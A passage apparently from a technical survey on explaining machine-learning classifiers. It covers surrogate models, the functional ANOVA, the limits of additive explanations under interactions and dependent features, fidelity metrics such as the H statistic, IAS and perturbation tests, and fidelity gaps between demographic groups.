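| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree has the best score on seven of the eight data sets, but on Ames Housing the linear surrogate is clearly better. The largest gain over the linear surrogate is on California Housing, which researchers normally use to predict house prices, a task with no decision boundary. On Wine, Digits and Covertype, even the best surrogate leaves between a third and a half of the variation unexplained. A surrogate explanation should therefore include its R². The neural tree's extra flexibility makes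 its explanations vary more between runs on some data sets, most of all on Digits.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a reader can still trace a path from the root of the tree to a leaf. But the splits in their experiments start out very soft. Their definition of the tree uses features scaled between 0 and 1, and on that scale a split that should output −1 or +1 never gets beyond about ±0.76 at the starting settings. Unless the later adjustment sharpens the splits, every case goes partly down both branches, and tracing a single path simplifies the surrogate, which is itself a simplification of the classifier.

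### Rebuilding the boundary exactly

Approximation is unnecessary for some classifiers. Many neural networks use the activation function ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the feature space into regions, and within each region its outputs before conversion to probabilities are linear functions of the features. The boundary between two classes therefore consists of flat pieces where the outputs for those classes are equal and no other class has a higher output. *EXPLORE* (Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner, 2024) computes these pieces from the network's weights for all the regions near a case. Other activation functions can be approximated with straight segments.

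The evaluation measured label agreement on random points near each case, counting only cases with at least two predicted classes nearby. The three data sets had five or six features each. The baselines were LIME and ROLEX, a newer method that samples in a sphere between the case and the nearest training case of another class.

| Data set | Number of classes | LIME | ROLEX | EXPLORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
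| Fetal Health | 3 | 0.686 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Prosper loans | 6 | 0.655 | 0.681 | 1.000 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 8 | 0.277 | 0.624 | 1.000 |

EXPLORE's score is 1.000 by construction, because the method compares the network with a rewritten form of the same network. The other two methods' scores are more informative, and suggest that a single local surrogate works poorly with many classes, since several boundaries may pass close to the same case. In one fetal health example, ROLEX modeled the nearest boundary but missed another nearby, beyond which the prediction would have changed to "pathological". This is a general weakness of sampling around the nearest boundary point. In the running example, such sampling finds the line x2 = −2/3 but misses the line x1 = 0, which is 0.5 away.

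As implemented, the exact method needs the network's weights, so someone with only query access can't use it. Computing time grows with the number of linear regions, and Heinrich and colleagues advise keeping the neighborhood small and selecting the relevant features beforehand. The result is also a long list of inequalities that is impractical to read directly, so the researchers summarize it with the share of the neighborhood that belongs to each class and the distance to the boundary along each feature.

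These summaries are easier to use than most coefficients. For one fetus that the network labeled "suspect", lowering the baseline heart rate by 0.4 beats per minute would have changed the label, while it would have had to rise by 9.9 to have the same effect. About half of the neighborhood belonged to "suspect" and half to "normal". In the running example, the label changes if x2 rises by 0.233 or x1 falls by 0.5, but no increase in x1 changes it.

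The overall distance to the boundary is harder to interpret. For another fetus, Heinrich and colleagues report that the nearest boundary point is 3.84 away in a straight line, using the features' original units. This distance combines a change of 3.6 beats per minute with changes in contractions per 1,000 seconds and in the percentage of time with abnormal variability. If the heart rate were recorded in beats per second, the same change would count as only 0.06, and a different boundary point could be the nearest. Vlassopoulos and colleagues avoid this dependence on units by requiring features that are already standardized and decorrelated. Even then, the explanation depends on treating one standard deviation of heart rate as equivalent to one of contractions, which is a medical judgment that can't be derived from the classifier.

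## What a sum of one-feature curves leaves out

An analyst can get per-feature curves by fitting them to the classifier's scores, averaging its predictions or binning its attributions. Adding up the curves always gives a score of the form h0 + h1(x1) + … + hp(xp). Scores of this form can't produce some decision boundaries, even with a better fitting method or more flexible curves.

### Boundaries that a sum of curves can draw

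With two features and a threshold t, the surrogate's boundary is the set of points where

h1(x1) + h2(x2) = t − h0.

If h2(x2) is simply x2, this becomes x2 = t − h0 − h1(x1). Since h1 can have any shape, the surrogate can reproduce any boundary that meets each vertical line once, such as a wave or a staircase. It can also produce closed boundaries. The curves x1² and x2² with a threshold of 0.5 give a circle, and a curve with two peaks for x1 plus a curve with one peak for x2 can give two separate regions.

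An additive surrogate can exactly reproduce the decision boundary of a classifier that has an interaction. Suppose a lender's classifier rejects a loan when the monthly payment times the number of months exceeds 20,000 dollars. The product is an interaction, but taking logs turns the rule into log(payment) + log(months) > log(20,000), a sum of two curves. The surrogate would give every loan the same label as the classifier, although its scores would be on a different scale.

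Whether a sum of one-feature curves can match a boundary also depends on the choice of features. The additive score x1² − x2² is positive wherever x1 is farther from zero than x2, and its boundary consists of the two diagonals of the square. If the features were instead the sum u = x1 + x2 and the difference v = x1 − x2, the same score would be u·v, and no sum of a curve for u and a curve for v could have that boundary.

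### The exclusive-or pattern

The pattern in u and v is the exclusive-or, in which the class depends on whether two features have the same sign. Suppose the class is positive when x1 and x2 have the same sign and negative when they differ. An additive surrogate that got this right would have to satisfy four inequalities at the corners of the square:

- h0 + h1(1) + h2(1) > t
- h0 + h1(−1) + h2(−1) > t
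- h0 + h1(1) + h2(−1) ≤ t
- h0 + h1(−1) + h2(1) ≤ t

The left sides of the first two inequalities add up to 2·h0 + h1(1) + h1(−1) + h2(1) + h2(−1), which must be greater than 2t. The left sides of the last two add up to the same expression, which must be at most 2t. These can't both be true, so no such surrogate exists.

The proof holds for curves of any shape, including discontinuous ones, and for any threshold. It also covers surrogates that convert the sum to a probability, because a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the sum. With more than two features, the same argument applies to any two of them while the others stay fixed.

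For any input with nonzero features, flipping the sign of x1, x2 or both gives three mirror images. An additive surrogate must mislabel at least one of these four inputs, so if the features are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], it mislabels at least a quarter of all inputs. A surrogate that labels an input positive only when both features are positive reaches this minimum.

The running example has the same pattern, centered on the point where the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = −2/3 cross, so no set of curves can reproduce its boundary either.

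### Main effects and interactions

To find out how much of a score the curves can capture, one can split it into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to groups. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition, named after the analysis of variance:

F(x) = f0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk) + … + f1…p(x1, …, xp)

Here f0 is the mean score, the functions fj are the main effects, and the remaining terms are interactions among two or more features. This decomposition has the same form as the one behind the Shapley values. When the features are independent, each component is the average score with its features fixed at the given values, minus the components for all smaller subsets of those features.

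Each component then averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever the values of the others. The components are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the score.

In the running example, the mean score is 0. The main effect of x1 is 2·x1, the main effect of x2 is zero, and the interaction is 3·x1·x2. Their variances are 4/3, 0 and 1, which add up to 7/3.

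A product in the classifier's formula can contribute to a main effect as well as an interaction, and how much of the variance each explains depends on the range of x2. The main effect 3.5·x1 accounts for 94% of the variance when x2 ranges from 0 to 1, but the interaction accounts for all of the variance when x2 ranges from −1 to −1/3, where both curves are flat.

The full decomposition has one component for every subset of the features, so thirty features give more than a billion components. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the usual compromise of computing only the main effects and selected pairwise interactions.

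### The best additive summary

Selbæk and Hammer assume that the features are mutually independent and that the classifier's score has finite variance. They prove that, among all functions of the form a0 + a1(x1) + … + ap(xp), the mean score plus the centered partial dependence curves has the smallest mean squared difference from the score. The share of the variance that this sum leaves unexplained, 1 − R², is the variance of the interactions divided by the variance of the score.

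The proof has three steps:

1. When the features are independent, the partial dependence at a value of xj equals the average score among cases with that value. The centered curves are therefore the main effects fj.
2. Every interaction averages zero at any fixed value of any single feature. Multiplying it by a function of one feature and averaging therefore gives zero, so the interactions are uncorrelated with every additive function.
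3. Let A be the mean plus the main effects, and I the sum of all the interactions, so that F = A + I. For any additive function a, the cross term in the squared error vanishes, which leaves E[(F − a)²] = E[(A − a)²] + E[I²].

The last term doesn't depend on a, and the other is zero when a equals A.

Selbæk and Hammer say the theorem makes explicit a known consequence of the functional ANOVA. They trace the decomposition to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. Ilya Sobol later developed it for sensitivity analysis, the study of how a mathematical model's inputs affect its output. In 2007, Giles Hooker extended it to dependent inputs.

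The theorem lets us distinguish a bad set of curves from a classifier that no set of curves could describe well. If interactions make up 40% of the variance, no additive surrogate can exceed an R² of 0.6. Selbæk and Hammer argue that explaining a complex model with curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model directly to the data. That is right if the black box has learned the true relationship. If it hasn't, the two sets of curves differ, because only the ones that explain the classifier describe its mistakes.

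### The running example

By the theorem, the best additive surrogate for the running example is 2·x1. Its R² is (4/3)/(7/3) = 4/7, or about 0.57. Its typical error, the square root of the interaction variance, is 1 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73.

The surrogate labels an input positive whenever x1 is positive. The classifier gives the same label when x2 is above −2/3 and the opposite label when x2 is below it, so the two agree on 5/6 of all inputs. For inputs with x2 below −2/3, the surrogate's R² is −18, meaning that its squared error is 19 times that of predicting a score of 0 for every input.

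| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Label agreement | R² of 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 5/6 | 4/7 |
| x2 above −2/3 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.72 |
| x2 below −2/3 | 1/6 | 0 | −18 |

Even with 83% label agreement, the explanation is wrong for every applicant in the strip, and the two curves don't show where the strip lies.

The additive surrogate that best fits the scores isn't the one that best matches the labels. If the curve for x2 drops by 2 when x2 is below −2/3 and is otherwise flat, the surrogate labels everything in the strip negative. This is right for half of the strip, so label agreement rises to 11/12, but R² falls from 4/7 to 2/7. No additive surrogate can agree on more labels, because the four-corner argument requires errors that add up to at least one whole region, and the smallest regions, the two inside the strip, each contain 1/12 of the inputs. Label agreement reported for curves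 fitted to scores by least squares is therefore a number that the fit wasn't designed to maximize.

### What changes when features depend on one another

Both steps that use independence fail when features are dependent. Partial dependence no longer equals the average score among cases with a given feature value, and interactions can correlate with single features. Selbæk and Hammer note that the R² of the summed partial dependence curves is then no longer an upper bound and can be negative.

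One consequence of the theorem gives a test for dependence. When the features are independent, multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient can't improve the surrogate, because the best coefficients are all 1. If refitting does help on new cases, the features are probably dependent. But features can be dependent even when refitting doesn't help. When x2 always equals x1 in the running example, the partial dependence curves miss the term 3·x1². Refitting can't make up for this, because x1 and x1² are uncorrelated and the best coefficient for the curve 2·x1 is still 1.

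The averages that define the functional ANOVA also give misleading components when features are dependent. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, consider a linear score with two normally distributed features. If the score is x1 + x2 and the correlation is 0.8, averaging over cases with a given x1 gives a main effect of 1.8·x1, because a high x1 usually comes with a high x2. Likewise, the main effect of x2 is 1.8·x2. Together they overshoot the score, so the formula adds an interaction of −0.8·x1 − 0.8·x2, although the score has none. The variances of the three components add up to 8.8, while the variance of the score is 3.6.

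Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA avoids this by finding all the components together. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) state it as a least-squares problem in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. The sum of the components must be as close as possible to the score, and each component must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. So an interaction between x1 and x2 can't contain anything that a curve for x1 or x2 could express, but the two main effects may correlate with each other. For the linear score, the solution has main effects x1 and x2 and no interaction.

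In the running example, suppose x2 equals x1 in half of the cases and is independent of it in the rest. Up to constants, the main effects become 2·x1 + x1² and x2², and the interaction becomes 3·x1·x2 − x1² − x2². The curve for x2 is no longer flat because, on these data, a sum of squares captures part of the product that the classifier computes.

The solution is unique only if the data cover enough combinations of values. Ferrere and colleagues assume that the data's density is bounded away from zero throughout a box, so every combination in it must occur with some frequency. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) requires the joint density to be at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if any group of features were independent of the others. Real tables with impossible combinations, such as a retired child, violate both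 conditions. When x2 always equals x1, the decomposition isn't unique, which is why several different pairs of curves could reproduce the score on those data.

Ferrere and colleagues also show how to write the components explicitly. They multiply polynomials that average zero over the range of each feature, then divide the product by the density of those features. Computing a correlation multiplies by the density again, which cancels the division, and the zero-average polynomials make the result zero. Regressing the classifier's scores on these functions gives the decomposition, using only queries to the classifier. The densities have to come from the data, however, and Ferrere and colleagues leave the accuracy of the resulting estimates to later work.

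With two features, Hooker's main effects still add up to the best additive surrogate. With three or more they may not, because an interaction between x1 and x2 can correlate with x3. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The classifier's score is x1·x2, and a third feature, x3, which the classifier ignores, equals that product in 95% of cases. Hooker's decomposition correctly assigns the whole score to the interaction. The best additive surrogate is 0.9·x3, which has an R² of 0.81 and gives the same label as the classifier in 95% of cases. A reader of its curves would conclude that the classifier relies on x3 and ignores the other two features. For an audit, this is worse than a poor fit, because the high fidelity makes the wrong explanation look trustworthy.

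### Measuring interaction strength

The H statistic comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It compares the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate curves. If features j and k don't interact, the joint function is exactly that sum. With all partial dependence functions centered to average zero over the n cases,

H²jk = Σ [PDjk(xj, xk) − PDj(xj) − PDk(xk)]² / Σ PDjk(xj, xk)²

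where both sums run over the cases. The result is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two curves miss. In the running example, the joint partial dependence is the score itself, so H² = 1/(7/3) = 3/7.

Since the denominator includes only the pair's own effect, an interaction that barely affects the score can have a large H. Adding a term 20·x3 to the running example's score would leave H² for x1 and x2 at 3/7, although their interaction would make up less than 1% of the variance. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the total variance of the score when only influential interactions matter. They also define a version for a single feature, which tests whether it interacts with any other feature, and one for triples.

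Friedman and Popescu wanted to understand the real relationship behind the data, so they worried about spurious interactions that a model learns from correlated features. To judge whether H, their measure of interaction strength, is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly generated artificial outcomes from an additive model, retrained the full model on them and recomputed H. Someone explaining an existing classifier doesn't need this step, because even a spurious interaction is part of what the classifier computes. If the classifier has no interaction between two features, the estimated H for that pair is exactly zero even in a small sample, because all the partial dependence functions average over the same cases.

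Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose a single number for the whole model. Their interaction strength, IAS, is the squared error of the summed accumulated local effects curves, relative to always predicting the mean score:

IAS = Σ [F(x) − FALE(x)]² / Σ [F(x) − f0]² = 1 − R²

For a random forest, IAS ranged from 0.06 on bicycle rentals to 0.30 on abalone data, so the same kind of model can be nearly additive on one data set and much less so on another. With 1,000 cases and ten features, computing IAS takes about 21,000 queries, while computing H for all 45 pairs at every case takes about 55 million.

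In the running example, IAS and H² are both 3/7 when the features are independent. They diverge as the features become dependent, although the classifier stays the same:

| Relation between x1 and x2 | H² | IAS | Variance left unexplained by the best additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Equal in half of the cases | 0.463 | 0.362 | 0.356 |
| Always equal | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

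Molnar and colleagues write that an IAS of zero means the model has no interactions. The last row is a counterexample, since the curves match the score on every case only because x1 and x2 never differ. IAS measures how well the curves predict the classifier's scores on data like these, and H comes closer to measuring whether the classifier combines the two features. An analyst with dependent features should report both, because a low IAS alongside a high H suggests that the curves fit well only while the features vary together.

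IAS also combines all interactions into one number, so it doesn't show which features interact. H can identify them, but its pairwise version misses some interactions among three features. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the function x1 + x3 + x2·x3 − 2·x2·x3·x4, in which x2 and x4 have no main effects. If the features are independent and average zero, the joint partial dependence of x2 and x4 is flat, because every term that contains either one also contains x3, so their H is zero divided by zero.

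*General Pitfalls* advises considering an interaction among several features only if all the smaller interactions among them are significant, on the grounds that interactions usually weaken quickly as they involve more features. In this function, the rule would skip the three-way term because x4 has no pairwise interaction with x2 or x3. Yet if the features are uniform on [−1, 1], that term has a variance of 4/27, compared with 3/27 for x2·x3, the only pairwise interaction. The single-feature version of H would detect the three-way term, because it would show that x4 interacts with other features despite having no pairwise interactions.

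## Measuring how faithful the curves are

An additive surrogate leaves out any interactions the classifier computes, so anyone relying on its curves needs to know how much is missing. Common measures of this can disagree. In the running example, the surrogate 2·x1 explains 57% of the variance in the classifier's scores and matches 83% of its labels, and an analyst could raise either figure above 95% without improving the curve for x1.

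### Scores and labels

Score fidelity compares the surrogate's scores F̂ with the classifier's scores F on cases that played no part in building the surrogate. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (F − F̂)², so it has the same units as the score. R² divides the same squared errors by the spread of the classifier's scores:

R² = 1 − Σ (F − F̂)² / Σ (F − mean of F)²

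An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always predicting the classifier's mean score. Negative values are worse than that.

Because R² is relative, one feature that is easy to reproduce can hide errors elsewhere. Suppose the running example had a third independent feature that added 10·x3 to the score. The surrogate 2·x1 + 10·x3 would have an R² of 0.97, up from 0.57, but its RMSE would still be 1 in log-odds because it would still miss the interaction between x1 and x2.

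Label agreement depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 3 (a probability of about 0.95), the classifier in the running example would label only 3.9% of inputs positive. The surrogate 2·x1 never exceeds 2, so it would label every input negative and still agree with the classifier 96% of the time. Label agreement is hard to interpret without the share of inputs in the classifier's most common class.

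### Accuracy on the true outcome

A surrogate that gives the same label as the classifier in 83% of cases can be more accurate than the classifier or much less accurate. Suppose the classifier in the running example is right about 90% of real cases, and the surrogate gives the opposite label only in the strip where x2 is below −2/3. If all the classifier's mistakes fall in the strip, the surrogate corrects them and is right 93% of the time. If none of them do, the surrogate is right 73% of the time.

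Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compares how well a linear surrogate imitates a regression network with how accurately it predicts the true outcomes. He measures imitation with a linearity score, the R² between the network's predictions and those of the best linear surrogate. On medical insurance cost data, a small network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. The network's linearity score was 0.92, but the linear surrogate predicted the true costs with an R² of only 0.67. The surrogate imitated the network well but missed what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

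The surrogate's 0.67 is oddly low, however. If the network predicted the true average cost for every combination of features, its best linear surrogate would match the linear model trained directly on the costs, with an R² of about 0.92 × 0.87 = 0.80. The surrogate can only do worse than the directly trained model if the network's errors are linearly related to the features. A shortfall of 0.11 would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's own R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical bills. Some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate or from the choice of test cases.

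A low linearity score is not evidence against feature curves. In Eshbaugh's synthetic test, where the outcome is x·sin(x) plus noise, the linearity score is −0.01, but a single curve could reproduce the network exactly because the network has only one input.

His third experiment used California house prices. He trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range and tested it there and on the bottom and top tenths. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and at the top, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. In the middle, the surrogate's error on the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's, while at the top it was 0.086 lower, because the network predicted poorly for incomes outside its training range. The linearity score therefore did not show that the network had become unreliable.

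### Perturbation tests

Perturbation tests change a case's features and check whether the score responds as the explanation implies. Faithfulness correlation replaces random subsets of features with their averages, then correlates the drops in the score with the summed attributions of the replaced features. Infidelity makes small random changes to the features and measures the squared difference between the actual change in score and the change the attributions imply.

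Correlation ignores errors that are the same for every subset. In the running example, the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.9 has a score of −0.35. The table compares two explanations of this case. The surrogate's curves attribute 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, while the Shapley values are 0.325 and −0.675, each 0.675 lower.

| Features replaced by their average | Actual drop in the score | Drop implied by the curves | Drop implied by the Shapley values |
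|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.35 | 1 | 0.325 |
| x2 | −1.35 | 0 | −0.675 |
| Both | −0.35 | 1 | −0.35 |

The curves have a faithfulness correlation of 1, even though they are off by 1.35 in every row and imply the wrong label. The Shapley values add up to the score exactly, but their correlation is only 0.75. Replacing features with averages can also create inputs unlike the data, so a poor result may reflect how the classifier extrapolates.

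*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four perturbation measures, including faithfulness correlation and infidelity, on a transparent model with known correct explanations. According to Selbæk and Hammer, the study concluded that the measures did not recover the correct fidelity scores and therefore could not rank explanations reliably.

If the model's additive parts are known, an explainer's contributions can be compared with them directly, without perturbation. Carmichael and Scheirer used cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite ones. They also checked whether the explainers whose contributions added up to the best predictions had the most correct contributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20, for an additive model of the FICO credit data, to 1.00, for a neural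 network on the COMPAS data, so good predictions did not guarantee correct contributions.

SHAP came closest to the true contributions on every real data set, while partial dependence did badly even on additive models, with a distance of 0.82 on COMPAS. That result is suspicious because partial dependence recovers an additive model's curves exactly, up to a constant. Carmichael and Scheirer added the missing constants to SHAP's contributions before scoring them. If they didn't do the same for partial dependence, the constants could account for much of its error.

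### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer's test, published in September 2026, is more direct. If the curves describe how a model uses its features, adding them up should reproduce the model's predictions. The test computes the curves on training cases, reads each curve at a new case's value for that feature, and adds the readings. It then shifts every total by the same constant to get the right average. It fits no other parameter, so a flexible second model can't make up for bad curves.

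They used 13 real data sets with 270 to 8,192 rows, eight for classification and five for predicting a number. They also built nine synthetic designs, in which they controlled the strength of the interactions and the correlation between features. They trained random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines on each, and repeated everything over 20 random splits of the data. For SHAP and LIME, they first binned the attributions into curves. The table gives averages over the real data and the four kinds of model. The AUC column covers only the classification tasks.

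| Source of the curves | R² against the model | R² with each curve's values shuffled | R² after fitting a coefficient to each curve | AUC on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 data sets. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects performed too similarly to separate, even though accumulated local effects were designed for dependent features. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the method's difficulty with interactions may offset its advantage under dependence, but they did not test this.

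After refitting, SHAP's lead over partial dependence shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of its advantage comes from the size of the effects rather than the shapes of the curves. This matters more to a reader who adds up heights from the plots than to one who only wants to know where a curve rises or falls.

Shuffling keeps the heights of each curve but assigns them to the wrong feature values. If a measure still gives a good result afterwards, it isn't responding to the curve's shape. In the running example, a shuffled version of the curve 2·x1 is typically uncorrelated with the score, so its R² is the negative of the curve's variance divided by the score's variance, or −4/7. The drop from 4/7 is large because the curve is steep. A curve with half the slope would start at 3/7 and fall only to −1/7. This explains why LIME, whose curves are too flat, has the smallest drop in the table.

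Binning averages over cases that share a feature value, so it picks up the effects of correlated features, which might have given SHAP and LIME an unfair advantage. To check, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own predictions without using any explanation, then fitted a coefficient to each resulting curve. The average R² was 0.781, lower than the 0.805 to 0.823 of partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP. Binning alone therefore doesn't account for SHAP's score, but after refitting, simple averages of the predictions score nearly as high as the best explanation.

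The ranking reversed on the five synthetic designs with independent features, where SHAP was worse than partial dependence every time, by 0.005 on average. The additive projection theorem predicts this, because partial dependence gives the best possible set of curves when features are independent, and SHAP's binned attributions only add noise. SHAP's lead on real data therefore depends on dependence among the features and doesn't show that SHAP is better in general.

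The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 on the true outcomes. An additive spline model fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900, slightly better than the SHAP curves at 0.895. A linear model on the raw features reached 0.883, better than the curves from LIME and accumulated local effects. Someone who needs only an additive predictor would therefore do at least as well by fitting one directly to the outcomes, without a black box.

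### Refitting as a sign of dependence

The theorem's test for dependence asks whether fitted coefficients improve the partial dependence curves. Selbæk and Hammer express the answer as a number, the refitting gain:

gain = (R² with fitted coefficients − R² without) / R² without

Both R² values come from held-out cases, and the coefficients need only one extra least-squares fit. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how the features are distributed. The synthetic designs show how the gain for partial dependence changes with the correlation between features:

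| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1% to 0.3% | −0.3% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.4% to 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 18.0% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 59.0% | 3.9% | 38.0% |

The gain grows with correlation, as predicted, but it doesn't measure correlation, because it also depends on the model. At a correlation of 0.85, it ranges from 3.9% to 59% across models fitted to the same data. Before refitting, the curves reproduced the tree-based models with an R² of about 0.9, compared with 0.54 for the neural network and 0.62 for the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that this is because trees can't predict values beyond those in their leaves, while smooth models can return extreme scores for inputs unlike the data, which distorts the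 height of the curves. Random forests have a negative gain even with independent features, so each kind of model needs its own baseline.

They conclude that leaving out the coefficients lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tables, which matches their synthetic designs with a correlation of 0.3. On the 13 real data sets, however, refitting raised the average R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. The 1% to 2% estimate is therefore too optimistic, either because the real data are more strongly dependent than those synthetic designs or because a few data sets with badly scaled curves account for most of the difference.

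The diagnostic can also indicate dependence when there is none. In the running example with independent features, halving the slope of the x1 curve cuts R² from 4/7 to 3/7, and fitting a coefficient of 2 restores it, a gain of 33%. Part of LIME's large gain on real data arises this way. The diagnostic can miss dependence too, as it does when x2 always equals x1, so a small gain doesn't show that the features are independent.

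### Measures that preferred damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures themselves. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves, in units of each curve's standard deviation, then shuffled them, and recorded how often each measure ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Besides faithfulness correlation and infidelity, they tested max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in an explanation when the input moves slightly, and sparseness and complexity, which measure how concentrated the attributions are on a few features.

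| Measure | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| R² of the rebuilt model | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

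The shuffled curves usually scored better than the real ones on infidelity. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to infidelity largely testing the size of the attributions, which shuffling leaves intact. On complexity and sparseness, the damaged explanation scored better at every level of noise, because noise tends to inflate a few features and so concentrates the attributions. The same fault appears in the earlier case from the running example, where the curves give x1 all the credit, which is as concentrated as an explanation can be, but get the label wrong.

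Their own measure did no better than faithfulness correlation, and they don't claim it did, but it adds a comparison with the best additive summary of the model. They concede that damaging the curves, rather than the attributions behind them, may favor some of the measures.

Max-sensitivity does well in the test partly because the only two kinds of damage used, noise and shuffling, both make curves jagged. Flattening every curve to zero would also be severe damage, but the result would get a perfect max-sensitivity score because a flat explanation never changes. Max-sensitivity measures stability and should not be used as a measure of fidelity.

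### What the rebuilding test leaves out

Selbæk and Hammer explained classifiers on the probability scale, so their R² doesn't measure how well the curves reproduce log-odds. They chose this scale because forests often return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which the analyst must clip to some limit before converting them to log-odds. A limit of one in a million turns a probability of 1 into a log-odds of 13.8, while a limit of one in a thousand turns it into 6.9. On one data set where 60% of the predictions were at the extremes, the R² of the partial dependence curves fell to −2.11, which they attribute entirely to the limit. They recommend setting the limit from the number of trees, which removes most of the problem, and reporting the share of extreme predictions.

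All the data sets are tabular, with mostly continuous features. Selbæk and Hammer excluded any data set in which more than 60% of the columns take only two values, because the curve for such a column has only two points and can't distinguish one method from another. This removed a credit data set, so the results provide little evidence about lending models built on yes-or-no features.

Selbæk and Hammer also removed a data set of telescope signals because partial dependence failed so badly on one support vector machine that this result dominated every average. Partial dependence had also done badly on the telescope data that Tan and colleagues used. The average of 0.702 is therefore somewhat too favorable to partial dependence, and Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the exclusion removes evidence for their own thesis.

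The test uses only one-feature curves, so showing interactions can't raise an explanation's score. It also doesn't measure whether people can read the curves, so an explanation that spreads its content over forty features could score well but be useless to a reader.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

Average fidelity can be high even when fidelity is poor for some of the people a classifier scores. Suppose that in the running example one case in ten belongs to a minority, and half of the minority has x2 below −2/3. If the overall distribution of x2 stays the same, about 13% of the majority is in that strip. Label agreement is then 50% for the minority and 87% for the majority, but still 83% overall.

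Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, defined two measures of such gaps. The first is the average fidelity minus that of the group with the lowest fidelity, 33 percentage points in this example. The second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, here 37 points. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four data sets, then explained them with LIME, SHAP, an additive surrogate and a small decision tree. The table shows the first measure for the neural networks, in percentage points of label agreement.

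| Data set and groups | Additive surrogate | Decision tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by sex | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 13.5 | 11.5 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large in the law student data, which has five racial groups, and small in most other cases. The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest. SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, but that is because its attributions always add up to the model's score, so it doesn't show that the individual attributions are equally good for everyone.

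Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to narrow the gaps between groups. Retraining LIME's local models with more weight on the cases they had got wrong did so for neural networks on three of the four data sets. Balancing the groups in the decision tree's training data mostly didn't help. Making the law school network fairer cut the tree's average gap between groups from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the fairer network predicted that over 99% of students would pass, so the tree had almost nothing to reproduce.

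They also proved that a surrogate preserves the difference in positive rates between two groups if and only if its average signed error is the same for both. This is useful for an auditor who studies only those rates, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the running example, the classifier and the surrogate each label half of each group positive, so the surrogate preserves the difference even though it gives half of the minority the wrong label.

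Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated 20,000 cases to study what causes gaps in LIME's fidelity between two groups. Changing the groups' shares of the training data produced a gap of at most 1.6 points. When the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed by group, the gap reached 27.6 points for a neural network. This difference is an interaction between the feature and the group, so collecting more data on the smaller group wouldn't remove it. When group affected the outcome, the gap was smaller if the model had access to the group attribute. On the income data, with equal numbers of men and women in training, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 points across four models.

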